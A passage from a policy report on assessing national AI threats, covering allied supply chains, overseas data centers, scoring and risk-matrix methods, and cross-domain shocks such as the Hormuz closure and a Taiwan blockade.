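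Partners could become more important as market shares change. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which is used in the fiber-optic cables that AI data centers need in large quantities. The United States, Canada and Belgium have a small production network, and the researchers think orders from data center builders could pay for its expansion. This would take time, as new rare earth mines outside China need about eight years on average.

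The researchers' main conclusion is that the United States can't match China's scale alone and has to pool demand and production with its partners. The scores support the first half of this conclusion. They provide little evidence for the second, because putting countries in one bloc assumes the cooperation that a threat assessment is supposed to examine. The researchers acknowledge that these countries differ in their attitudes to China and argue only that all of them have strong incentives to work with the United States. The choice of bloc also matters. The G7+ includes Canada and Mexico, but Pax Silica excludes them, according to Bean. India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration but are not in the G7+.

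### Data centers in partner countries

The Gulf states are not in Rhodium's bloc, but they may become important to American AI as places to build data centers. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia for the most advanced AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the opening paper of a nine-month project, is a good guide to the arguments.

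One argument for building data centers abroad is that slow grid connections delay American projects. Local opposition is also growing. Some counties have imposed moratoriums on new data centers, and several state legislatures are considering statewide ones. Gulf governments offer cheap energy, quick permits and investment from their sovereign wealth funds. Companies also have a commercial reason to build near their customers, because distance slows a model's answers.

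The shortage argument is weaker than it sounds. Brookings notes that the United States is already among the fastest countries at getting power to a new site. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that American projects moved faster than those in most other countries. It also warned that grid capacity, permits and public patience were becoming tighter constraints. A slow American site should therefore be compared with one in the few countries that are quicker.

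However, a foreign data center gives intelligence services and disloyal insiders another place to steal model weights or tamper with them. The host's laws, even in a closely allied country, may let its government demand data or changes to how the site operates. If much of American AI came to depend on a few foreign sites, the host countries could use that dependence as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and the United States might feel obliged to defend them, as people already argue about Taiwan and its chip factories. Even if a host promises not to interfere with a data center, someone else could bomb it. Reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

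Brookings does not yet rate any of these risks, and leaves their likelihood and severity to later papers. Google, which builds data centers, funds the project through its charitable arm. The paper argues that the useful question is which kinds of computing can go to which countries, and on what terms. That seems right, but separating the kinds of computing solves less than one might hope. Training does not need to be near users, so the security case for keeping it at home is strong. But a site that only answers questions still needs a copy of the weights, so a thief could steal the same model from it. An interruption there would do less harm, because a company can send users' questions to another site more easily than it can move a half-finished training run.

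CNAS (2025) recommended continuing to work with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on data centers, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in computing power. An assessor could track that condition from year to year, but a promise not to read the data is much harder to verify.

### Dependence on the United States

Allies also worry that the United States might fail them. In *The Great AI Game*, written for the Austrian institute oiip in cooperation with the country's defense ministry, Späth (2026) argues that virtually no state except the United States and China can hope to control every layer of AI technology. Several layers are each dominated by one or two companies, so no amount of money would buy full independence. The realistic choice is between forms of "managed dependency", in which a government decides whom to rely on, diversifies where it can, and negotiates the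 terms.

Späth also thinks that most states are pursuing the wrong goal. The United States and China are competing to have the best models, but other states can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building a leading model, because open models have repeatedly caught up with the best ones within months. He calls this pattern the "rubber-band dynamic" and says that it may not last.

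In 2026, other governments gained a reason to take the argument seriously. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model days after launch, when the discovery of a way around its safeguards led to an export control shutdown for all users. Goujon and colleagues report that this provoked a backlash from industry and middle powers and made open-weight models more attractive. An American assessor might classify the episode under models, as a safeguard that failed and an emergency measure that worked, while a ministry in Vienna could reasonably classify it as the loss of a foreign supplier without warning.

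American advice on exports can make worries about dependence on American AI seem justified. The Institute for Progress recommended that Washington favor cloud services run by American companies when it exports AI to countries that are not close allies, partly because these services generate more "stickiness" than hardware sales. The House report on Chinese models treated Chinese researchers' use of nearly the same word as evidence of a plan to create dependence. The two cases differ in important ways, including who could access the customer's data, but in both the customer may find it hard to leave the supplier.

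Similar doubts have surfaced in Asia. When India was debating whether to join Pax Silica, some commentators called it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to a separate Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis. That power was a reason to join as well as a reason for suspicion, and India signed. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*). Signing did not exempt countries from American controls. Four days after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the new American chip rule took effect, requiring a license for advanced chips going to Singapore.

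Managed dependency is a sensible description of where most countries stand, but it is hard to follow as a strategy. A buyer can't diversify away from ASML, and a small country has little to offer in a negotiation. Where diversifying is possible, it may mean using Chinese models, which an American assessment would record as a threat. Späth's two races are also in some tension, because if open models do catch up within months, it is not obvious why being first should be decisive even for the United States and China.

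An alliances rating in a taxonomy applies only from one country's perspective. If Austria moves its ministries onto American cloud services, the United States may rate the threat lower and Austria may rate it higher. A shared allied assessment would need a separate column for each country.

### Measuring an alliance

Alliances have no standard unit of measurement comparable to the gigawatt or the H100. Counting memberships can overstate a country's alignment. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then joined China's rival AI framework, the only country known to have signed both. In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that the State Department planned to press its partners to choose. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, quotes the draft letter: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It was not clear when the department would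 send the letter, or whether it would send it in that form. Counting memberships can also understate alignment. By the time the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, it had been withholding EUV machines from China for about seven years, which did more for American aims than most signatures have.

Behavior in a crisis is even harder to predict, because a crisis changes how much a country stands to lose by cooperating. The UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration eight months after Iranian drones had damaged data centers on its territory. That is mildly reassuring, but signing required little of the UAE, and it is weak evidence of what the country would do if it were struck again over something the United States had asked of it.

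Discounting allied capacity by the chance that it will be available can give a misleading score. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the partners would keep supplying the United States with chips and equipment. Multiplying their semiconductor score of 2.5 by 0.8 and adding the American 0.7 gives 2.7. But if the partners all act together, the real figure will be either 3.2 or 0.7, and a plan made for 2.7 would suit neither case. More probably, one or two partners would hold back, and the effect would depend heavily on which ones. Losing the Netherlands would lower an average across many products only slightly, even though no other country could replace it.

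Allied capacity is also easy to count twice. If an assessor lists TSMC's factories as a strength under supply chains and then rates the alliance with Taiwan highly because of them, the same fact improves two ratings. The simplest remedy is to record the factories once, in the physical domain, with their owner and location, and to use the alliances domain only for evidence about whether their output will remain available.

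The best evidence of that kind is probably conduct that requires the ally to give something up. For export controls, an analyst can record how many days pass between an American rule and an ally's equivalent, and how many of the same products the ally's rule covers. The November chip rule offers a test, because Japan, the United Kingdom and the UAE all signed the San Francisco Declaration days before the rule took effect. If any of them restricts Chinese companies' use of its own data centers in the following months, it will be giving up rental income. Enforcement needs a separate entry, since the text of a rule doesn't show whether anyone applies it. Even then, a lack of prosecutions could mean either that companies obey or that nobody is checking.

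Delivery commitments are the equivalent evidence for supplies. A contract that specifies quantities, dates and penalties is better evidence than a declaration of friendship, and a government's written promise not to restrict exports during a shortage is better still. Slower export licensing can give early warning, as with the withheld memory chips, but assessors will notice the delay only if they have already recorded the normal processing time. For joint projects such as the Pax Silica Fund, the figure to follow is the money paid out, recorded separately from the sums announced.

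Allies could keep the same kind of record about the United States. It might include how much notice Washington gives before restricting a product, whether partners get exemptions, and how long a ministry would need to switch suppliers.

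## How threats are rated and the ratings combined

The evidence in the five domains comes in different units, such as gigawatts, H100-equivalents and the number of days an ally takes to match an American rule, so a minister deciding which domain needs money first can't compare it directly. Assessors therefore convert the evidence into ratings, and often combine the ratings into a single figure. How they do this can change which threat or country ranks highest, even when nobody disputes the evidence.

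### From scenario to rating

Assessors usually start by writing a scenario, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of a heading such as "supply chains". A usable scenario specifies who does what, by when and with what effect, precisely enough for two people to agree afterwards on whether it happened. For the memory-chip ban, the scenario might be that an allied government stops licensing exports of high-bandwidth memory for at least six months during 2027, and that American companies install no more than half the AI servers they had planned.

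The next step is to estimate likelihood and consequence. Suppose experts put the chance of the ban at 2% to 8% and its cost at $20 billion to $60 billion. The expected loss then ranges from $0.4 billion to $4.8 billion, a twelvefold spread, compared with fourfold for the chance and threefold for the cost. An assessor who multiplies the midpoints and reports $2 billion hides most of that uncertainty.

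Confidence needs its own entry because it measures how good the evidence is, not how likely the event is. A 5% estimate for a flood may rest on a century of river records, while a 5% estimate for an export ban may rest on three people's guesses, which one new report could overturn. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American nonprofit that studies technological competition with China, also separates confidence about the present from confidence about the trend. SCSP's *Welcome to the Arena* (2025) reports high confidence that China led in advanced batteries, but low confidence that neither China nor the United States was clearly gaining. For commercial drones, it reports high confidence both that China led and that the trend favored China.

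The assessor then scores each threat and combines the scores within each domain. If the scores are averaged, adding trivial threats to the list lowers the result even though the country is no safer. For example, two threats scored 9 and 1 average 5, but adding three more threats scored 1 cuts the average to 2.6. Adding up expected losses avoids this problem, as long as no threat appears twice. When threats share a cause, the sum is still the correct expected total loss, but it understates how bad a single year could be. Where nobody can estimate losses, reporting the worst threat in the domain is probably better than reporting an average.

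### The SCSP scorecard

SCSP has also published a full scoring method, the Tech Scorecard. It compares the positions of the United States and China in a technology rather than estimating the likelihood of harm, so a low American score is at most evidence of a vulnerability. But its analysts, like threat assessors, must turn very different kinds of evidence into comparable numbers.

SCSP scores each technology in five categories: innovation leadership, industrial capacity, market ecosystem, talent pipeline and national leverage, which covers government policy and alliances. The work has six steps:

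1. Analysts choose metrics that suit the technology.
2. They give each metric high, medium or low importance, with less weight for redundant measures and unreliable data.
3. They collect the data, using substitutes or expert judgement to fill gaps.
4. They score both countries from 1 to 5 on each metric.
5. They judge which country each metric is moving toward.
6. They calculate a weighted average for each category, and the country with the higher score leads it.

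In SCSP's *The Tech Scorecard Methodology*, a score of 1 means a country has a negligible presence, a 3 means it is at the global industry standard, and a 5 means it sets the global benchmark.

The choice of metrics can determine the result of an assessment. ARI's *The Weakest Link*, a comparison of American and Chinese inputs to AI, gives a projection that China would produce 77,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2025, against roughly 40,000 in the United States. It also reports that the United States kept its lead in attracting elite AI researchers through 2022. Both are sensible measures of talent, but China leads on the first and the United States on the second.

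Importance labels have a similar effect, since someone has to assign numbers to them. Suppose the United States scores 5 on one metric of high importance and 3 on two of medium importance, while China scores 4 on all three. If "high" has a weight of 3 and "medium" a weight of 2, China leads the category 4.0 to 3.9. If "high" has a weight of 5 instead, the United States leads 4.1 to 4.0. Under SCSP's rule, either margin is enough to name a leader. It would be safer to call such a category too close to judge.

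SCSP's experts label each technology "US lead", "contested" or "China lead" after considering how many of the five categories each country leads and by how much. SCSP does not average the categories into an overall score, because doing so would lose detail and require assumptions about how much each category matters. For example, SCSP's *State of Competition* (2026) finds that the United States leads in designing small modular nuclear reactors, while China leads in the capacity to build and deploy them. In self-driving cars, according to a summary by NewsUSA, the United States leads in innovation and China in manufacturing, and the two are nearly tied in funding. An average would hide the manufacturing result, which an official worried about dependence on Chinese parts needs.

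However, experts who choose one of the three labels still have to weigh a lead in manufacturing against a lead in innovation, even though they don't write the weights down. SCSP acknowledges that expert judgement makes the method subjective, and tries to limit this by using several experts and clear scoring rules.

### Ratings in money

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, proposes that organizations replace colored charts with financial estimates. The taxonomy divides threats to an organization's AI systems into nine domains, including misuse, privacy and unreliable outputs. The paper describes its workflow as having six steps but lists only five. An analyst examines how exposed the system is, identifies the relevant threats, and turns each into a concrete scenario. For example, "misuse" becomes an outsider planting malicious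 instructions in text that a model reads. The analyst then uses expert opinion and past data to estimate how often the scenario will happen and what it will cost, and sets aside a financial reserve.

Because frequency and cost are both uncertain, the calculation uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random number of incidents for one year and a random cost for each, adds up the losses, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a range of possible annual losses. An organization might then hold enough money to cover its losses in 95% of the simulated years.

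This works well for frequent incidents but can be misleading for rare ones. The data center in the first section's example has a 1% chance each year of losing $200 million to a saboteur. In about 99% of the simulated years it loses nothing, so the 95% reserve for that threat is zero. The threats that matter most to national security are often of this kind, so an assessor who borrows the method should also report the expected loss and the worst plausible loss.

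### Why multiplying ranks misleads

Many assessors have no financial estimates and use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and consequence along the other. They often number the bands and multiply the two numbers. In the example below, each scale runs from 0 to 1 and has three equal bands. A loss of 1 is the worst outcome considered.

| | Probability | Loss | Ranks | Score | Expected loss |
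|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat X | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2 × 2 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Threat Y | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1 × 3 | 3 | 0.29 |

Threat X gets the higher score, although threat Y has more than twice the expected loss. This happens partly because the bands discard information. Probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 both become a 2, while 0.30 and 0.35 fall into different bands. A score of 2 × 2 can represent any expected loss from 0.11 to 0.44. Multiplying the ranks adds another error, because it treats a 2 as twice a 1, although the ranks only give the bands' order. Narrower bands would reduce these errors but not eliminate them.

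In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. Cox also showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when more likely threats tend to do less harm.

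Combined ratings can rank threats less accurately than tossing a coin would. Suppose each scale has only two bands, divided at 0.5, and every threat's probability and loss add up to 0.75. A threat with a probability of 0.40 and a loss of 0.35 is low on both scales, and its expected loss is 0.14. A threat with a probability of 0.10 and a loss of 0.65 is high on one scale, so it gets a higher rating, but its expected loss is only 0.065. The ranking is wrong for every pair in which one threat is low on both scales and the other is high on one. AI threats may well follow this pattern, in which more probable threats do less damage, since chatbot fraud is common and does limited damage each time, while the loss of a major chip factory would be rare and do enormous damage.

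This problem affects some matrices more than others. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a matrix's ranking may or may not agree with a quantitative one, depending on how its designer assigns ratings to the cells. A careful designer can prevent the worst reversals, but not the loss of detail within each band.

### The case for matrices

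Talbot (2018), who defends risk matrices, values them mainly for keeping workshops on track, encouraging some consistency, and prompting discussion that can be more useful than the rating itself. He accepts that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading results with them. In a separate article, he argues that critics such as Cox study the matrix in isolation from its inputs. He compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't reflect how people use the drug.

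An experienced group would probably notice that threat Y was worse and overrule the score. But the people who set budgets may never hear the discussion and will see only the scores, 4 and 3. If the group has to use its own knowledge to correct the matrix, it should record that knowledge too.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative assessment that uses ranges of values and probability distributions. The mathematical case is strong, but precise-looking numbers can mislead as badly as a matrix's colors. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found many examples. In a demonstration with made-up data for downtown Chicago, the department presented a rise in a security index from 52.48 to 68.78 after improvements as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability.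 The reviewers could not tell whether this meant fewer deaths, smaller losses or something else. If each figure could be off by 20%, the true score might have fallen from 63 to 55.

In another presentation, a high metal fence with barbed wire scored 71 and a six-foot wooden fence scored 13. Nobody from the department could say whether the ratio between the scores was meaningful. The reviewers noted that estimates are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten even in mature fields such as flood assessment. Estimates of AI threats are unlikely to be more precise. A reasonable compromise is to use a matrix to organize the discussion, write a range of likelihood and loss beside each threat, and rank the threats by those ranges. Where two ranges mostly overlap, the assessor can leave the order of those threats undecided.

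### Three ways to combine domains

After scoring each domain, an assessor may want one figure for the whole country. Suppose two countries have the following resilience scores out of 10, where a higher score means the country could better withstand a threat.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 8 | 6 |
| Electric power | 4 | 6 |
| Models | 8 | 6 |
| Alliances | 6 | 5 |
| Supply chains | 3 | 5 |
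| Mean | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Minimum | 3 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Country A rates as more resilient under the arithmetic mean, but country B does under the other two rules. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, penalizes uneven scores.

The rules differ in how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. With the mean, an extra point for models fully offsets a lost point for electricity, whatever the two scores are. With the minimum, the total is the lowest score, so strength in other domains never makes up for it. With the geometric mean, a low score becomes harder to make up for as it falls. Doubling one score offsets halving another, and a zero in any domain makes the total zero.

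These assumptions lead to different advice. If country A can raise one score by a point, the mean rises by the same amount whichever domain it chooses. The minimum rises only if the point goes to supply chains. The geometric mean also rises most if the point goes there, from 5.4 to 5.7, but a point elsewhere still raises it. A point in compute, for example, would raise it to 5.5.

The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts, a less obvious weakness. If the same assessors had used a scale from 5 to 15, every score would be 5 points higher and country A would have a slightly higher combined score than country B, even though neither country had changed. The geometric mean therefore makes sense only if zero means no resilience at all, and few scoring guides define zero that carefully.

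Weighting can also reverse the ranking produced by the mean. If supply chains count double, country B scores higher, by 5.5 to 5.3. The National Research Council cited a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that when members of a group have different priorities, there is no unique way to combine several measures into a ranking they would all accept. The reviewers concluded that the relative importance of different measures is a political question rather than a scientific one.

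Weights can also make most of a formula irrelevant. For the homeland security grants discussed in the first section, FEMA typically weighted threat at 20% and consequence at 80%, and set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant. Population dominated the consequence term, so the formula came close to ranking places by population. The reviewers recommended that FEMA say so openly. They also found that the Department of Homeland Security sometimes added threat, vulnerability and consequence and sometimes multiplied them, so the results can't be compared.

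An assessor who needs a single figure should therefore publish the domain scores with it and check whether the ranking changes under a different rule for combining them. In this example it does, and the useful finding is that country A has a serious weakness in supply chains.

### Is AI only as strong as its weakest input?

ARI argues for the minimum rule on the grounds that "AI systems are ultimately only as strong as their weakest input." The inputs it considers are compute, energy, data and talent. Without energy the chips can't run, without data the models can't be trained, and without talent nobody can build or deploy them.

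All of this is true, but it shows only that each input is necessary. The weakest-input claim also requires that, once a country has some of every input, only the scarcest one matters. A geometric mean also falls to zero when one input is missing, so the argument supports using a geometric mean just as well.

The contest between the United States and China is a rough test of whether the scarcest input sets the limit, because China has far less compute. Chan told the House select committee on China that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to human-level AI. If compute set the limit, the best Chinese models should be far behind, but Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7% in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

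That percentage is an example of misleading arithmetic. It appears to come from scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena's scale has no meaningful zero, so a percentage of the score means little. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means the American model would win about 56% of direct comparisons, so the lead was small, at least on the questions Arena's users ask. Five months later, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported that the top American systems were still ahead on benchmarks.

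China may have narrowed the gap partly by getting around its chip shortage through smuggling, renting chips abroad and distillation. Smuggled and rented chips are still compute, so they only ease the shortage, while distillation replaces some of a developer's own computing and data. The weakest-input claim holds up better for how many people a country's models can serve. DeepSeek's limits on free use suggest that a chip shortage can hold a developer back even when its models are good.

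Some inputs can replace one another more easily than others:

| Scarce input | Possible substitute | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Better algorithms | Developers with more chips can use the same algorithms |
| Efficient chips | More electricity | Less efficient chips still have to be available in large numbers |
| Human-written training data | Answers from a stronger model | The stronger model's owner can restrict access |
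| Software engineers | AI programming tools | Demand for the rarest skills may increase |
| Grid power | Backup generators | Fuel runs out |

Using better algorithms in place of more chips is probably the most important of these substitutions. If a new training method halves the computing that a model needs, a developer with 50,000 chips can do what used to take 100,000. This helps it catch up only while the method stays secret. Once a rival with 100,000 chips adopts the method, both can do twice as much as before, and the gap in chips matters again. Developers also need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

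Some kinds of data can't replace others, even in large quantities. ARI explains that the first stage of training uses trillions of words or pieces of words, while later stages need millions of carefully chosen examples and tasks with solutions. Extra web pages won't make up for a lack of those tasks. People may be easier to replace, since some companies say AI lets them do the same amount of software engineering with fewer workers.

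How much substitution is possible also depends on how long people have to arrange it. In the first hour after a transformer fails, more talent can't keep the chips running, so the minimum is a good rule for sudden interruptions. Over five years, a government can build power plants and its companies can redesign models to need fewer chips, so a rule that allows some substitution is better for a long race. Goujon and colleagues warn against concentrating on the current sources of American leadership while ignoring how China will use its own strengths. A fixed minimum rule could encourage that mistake because it treats today's scarcest input as a permanent limit.

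### Accidents and adversaries

Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence works best when a change in one doesn't affect the others. This is usually true of accidents such as storm damage, since a weak roof doesn't make a storm more likely to hit a building. But a terrorist may well look for the weakest building, a problem that DHS calls threat shifting.

Suppose a company has two identical data centers and would lose $200 million if either shut down. Each has a 10% chance a year of a serious equipment fault, and a fault has a 50% chance of shutting the center down. The company can cut that 50% either to 10% at one site or to 30% at both. Now suppose that instead of equipment faults, the company faces a saboteur who has a 20% chance of attacking once during the year, can see the defenses, and always chooses the weaker site.

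| | Expected annual loss from faults | Expected annual loss from the saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| No new protection | $20 million | $20 million |
| All protection at one site | $12 million | $20 million |
| Protection at both sites | $12 million | $12 million |

The two plans are equally good against faults. Protecting one site achieves nothing against the saboteur, who will attack the other instead. A conventional analysis that assigned each site a fixed 10% chance of attack would wrongly estimate that the first plan saves $8 million a year.

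The National Research Council judged that only the department's methods for natural hazards were good enough to support decisions, because the validity and reliability of the others were untested. It considered threat, vulnerability and consequence a sound way to organize information about terrorism, but objected to multiplying them as if they were independent. It suggested writing R = f(T,V,C) instead, which means that risk depends on all three in some way that the analyst has to work out. It also recommended models in which attackers respond to defenses, and methods that update the estimated chance of an attack as new evidence arrives.

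These alternatives also require assumptions. The example assumes that the saboteur knows everything about the defenses. A saboteur who knew less would sometimes attack the stronger site, which would reduce the advantage of protecting both sites, much as Brown and Cox found in their two-target example. An assessor could calculate the results for well-informed and poorly informed attackers, and prefer a defense that does reasonably well against both.

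AI threat lists include both faults and adversaries. The review advised against combining natural disasters and terrorism into one measure of risk, and recommended using different measures and comparing the two side by side. It was more optimistic about comparing remedies. For example, an AI company could ask how much a standby data center would reduce the harm from a flood and from sabotage without first deciding which was the greater threat.

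### Checking ratings against events

People use "validation" for several kinds of check. The National Research Council distinguishes verification, which shows that a model does the calculations its designers intended, from validation, which shows that its results match the world. Analysts often validate a model by comparing its past predictions with what happened. The contractors behind one of the department's terrorism models said that it had undergone "face validation", which meant that its results had not surprised experts, or that the team had adjusted the model when they did. This can catch blunders, but a model whose results match experts' expectations will also reproduce their mistakes.

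Huwyler tested the taxonomy against the 133 incidents reported in a public database between May and November 2025. It covered all of them, including 81 cases of misuse and 36 of unreliable outputs. This is good evidence that the categories cover the incidents people report, but it doesn't show that an analyst using the workflow would correctly estimate how often incidents happen or what they cost.

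SCSP's methodology paper does not describe checking its ratings against later events either, but SCSP's earlier ratings can be roughly compared with what happened. SCSP (2023) called AI contested. In January 2025 it said that the United States led and that China was narrowing the gap. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 Stanford's researchers thought China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead". SCSP was right that the gap was narrowing, but it is harder to say whether it was right about the U.S. lead, because "leadership" could mean being ahead by anything from a few weeks to several years.

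The newer scorecard is easier to test. "US lead" now means that China would need significant structural shifts or unexpected breakthroughs to close the gap within five years. If China caught up in two years, the rating would seem wrong, but someone defending it could always attribute the change to an unexpected breakthrough. SCSP could prevent this by stating in advance which developments would count as one.

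Ratings of rare threats are much harder to check. If an assessor gives each of 20 independent scenarios a 10% chance of happening in the coming year, about two should happen. If eight happened, that would show the ratings were far too low, but even if the ratings are accurate, there is a 12% chance that none will happen. If each scenario has a 1% chance, the chance that none will happen rises to 82%, so a year without any of them would be little evidence that the ratings were careful rather than guessed.

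Assessors can still test parts of a rating. The National Research Council criticized government modelers for never comparing their projection of Hurricane Ike's economic damage with the actual damage. The modelers said the storm had taken a different path, but the reviewers replied that the modelers could have rerun the model with the actual path. An assessor who had written a scenario about missile strikes on data centers could do the same with the March 2026 attacks in the Gulf by entering the sites Iran hit and comparing the predicted repair times with the actual ones.

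## Threats that cross domains

Domain ratings can each be accurate and still mislead when read together. One event may strike several domains, harm in one domain may spread to another, and several analysts may each count the same threat. Ignoring the first two problems makes a disastrous year look too unlikely, while double counting makes the total danger look too large. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

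### Common causes

A common cause is a single event that harms several domains at once. Suppose that compute, power, models, alliances and supply chains each face a 10% chance of serious disruption in any year. If these risks are independent, the chance that all five domains are seriously disrupted in the same year is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The chance that none is disrupted is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one is.

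Now suppose that an event with an 8% yearly chance would disrupt all five domains, and that each domain's total yearly chance of disruption stays at 10%. Other causes then disrupt each domain in about 2.2% of the years without that event, because 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022 is about 0.10.

| Chance in any year | Independent domains | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| A particular domain fails | 10% | 10% |
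| At least one fails | 41% | 18% |
| At least three fail | 0.9% | 8% |
| All five fail | 0.001% | 8% |

The ratings in the first row are identical, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart. A country in the second case has more years in which nothing fails, but in almost half of the years when something fails, everything does. A government that plans to cover a chip shortage by renting computing power from allies would usually succeed in the first case but usually fail in the second.

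Even if the common event had only a 1% chance of happening each year, it would make a failure of all five domains 1,000 times as likely as independence implies. An assessor who can't decide between 1% and 8% can therefore still tell that multiplying the separate ratings gives the wrong answer. This example is simplified, since few real events would be certain to disrupt all five domains.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

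The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 was a real common cause of threats in several domains. Shipping mostly stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) traces the effects on the AI industry. The closure disrupted about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG), and gas prices rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia. It also blocked about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers. The war also led to the Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers and created a risk that Gulf investors, short of oil revenue, would put less money into AI companies.

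A single conflict, the Iran war, would have given an assessor new entries under power, supply chains and compute. ORF America's *Beyond Oil* points out that Taiwan and South Korea lost fuel for their power stations and materials for their chips at the same time. The materials included helium, sulfur and bromine, according to Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026).

*Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) reports that LNG generated nearly 48% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025 and that Qatar supplied about a third of that LNG. Qatar also supplied 86% of Taiwan's helium imports. Taiwan therefore looked badly exposed to the crisis, but the chipmaker TSMC told Simorre in April that it had seen "no significant impact at this stage".

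Several things kept the harm from spreading. Taiwan's state energy company obtained LNG from other countries, including some cargoes originally bound for Japan and South Korea. Those two governments reportedly coordinated with Taiwan, partly because they wanted chip production to continue, so an alliance protected the power supply. TSMC had also expanded its helium recycling after an earlier shortage, and recovery rates now reach 80% to 90%. A factory that recovers 80% of its helium buys only the other 20%, so losing 86% of its purchases would reduce its helium supply by about 17%.

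TSMC could also afford higher power prices. Epoch AI puts its electricity bill for 2024 at about $3 billion, less than 3% of its revenue, and estimates that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten its factories. Some of the harm shifted to other companies. The state energy company expected extra costs of about $6.5 billion by early summer, and smaller chipmakers without recycling equipment faced higher costs and longer waits.

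These findings date from the first weeks of the crisis. The ratings agency Moody's, cited in Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026), thought that stored helium, long contracts and recycling would help only temporarily. *No Safe Harbor* (2026), a June report from the consultancy The Asia Group, argues that governments and businesses have repeatedly underestimated how fast harm spreads and how hard it is to predict where the pressure will be greatest. Taiwan's experience supports the point about prediction better than the point about speed. A figure such as 86% shows where harm could spread, but an assessor also needs to know what would hold it back and for how long.

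### Counting a threat more than once

In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan announced the indictment of nine people for smuggling AI servers with Nvidia chips to China. The accused included one Nvidia employee and two employees of the server maker Super Micro, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026*. A compute analyst would raise their threat rating because the servers add to a rival's computing power, and a supply chain analyst would raise theirs because the case shows a leak in distribution. An alliances analyst might lower theirs, because Taiwan was enforcing American rules at some cost to its own industry.

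Overlapping definitions cause some double counting, but it can also happen when the domains are perfectly distinct, because five analysts may each include the same war in their forecasts. In the common-cause example, the five ratings add up to 50%, although the chance of any disruption is only 18%. Forty of those 50 points come from one event counted five times.

The same mistake can inflate estimated losses. Suppose the 8% event would cost $100 billion, divided equally among the five domains. If each analyst records only the $20 billion that falls in their domain, the expected losses add up to $8 billion a year, which is correct. If each records the full $100 billion, the total is $40 billion. The simplest remedy is to give the event its own entry, with its probability and total cost, and to leave in each domain only the risk from other causes.

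### A blockade of Taiwan

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The games covered ships, fuel and electricity rather than AI, so tracing the harm into the AI domains requires adding links from other sources. Each link in the table combines a documented fact with an assumption.

| Link | Documented | Assumed |
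|---|---|---|
| Blockade to power | Taiwan runs mostly on imported fuel | Almost no fuel arrives for about nine weeks |
| Power to chips | TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024 | The government does not reserve power for chip factories |
| Chips to compute | Most of the world's advanced processors come from Taiwan | Stocks and factories elsewhere can't fill the gap |
| Compute to models | Compute and AI abilities have grown together | Better methods can't make up for missing chips |
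| Models to alliances | Most countries use AI built in the United States or China | The United States keeps scarce computing power for itself |
| Alliances to power | Japan lies on the convoy route and hosts American bases | Japan refuses to help |

The first link depends heavily on how people prepare and respond. According to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), if no ships got through, coal would run out in the ninth week and electricity would fall to 20% of normal. Natural gas would run out within 10 days in most of the games, according to Taiwan News. But if Taiwan had built up its stocks beforehand, it would still have about 80% of its electricity in the eighth week. In one game with American convoys, electricity fell to 35% and then recovered fully within the 20 weeks played, but over a hundred merchant ships were lost and there were thousands of casualties.

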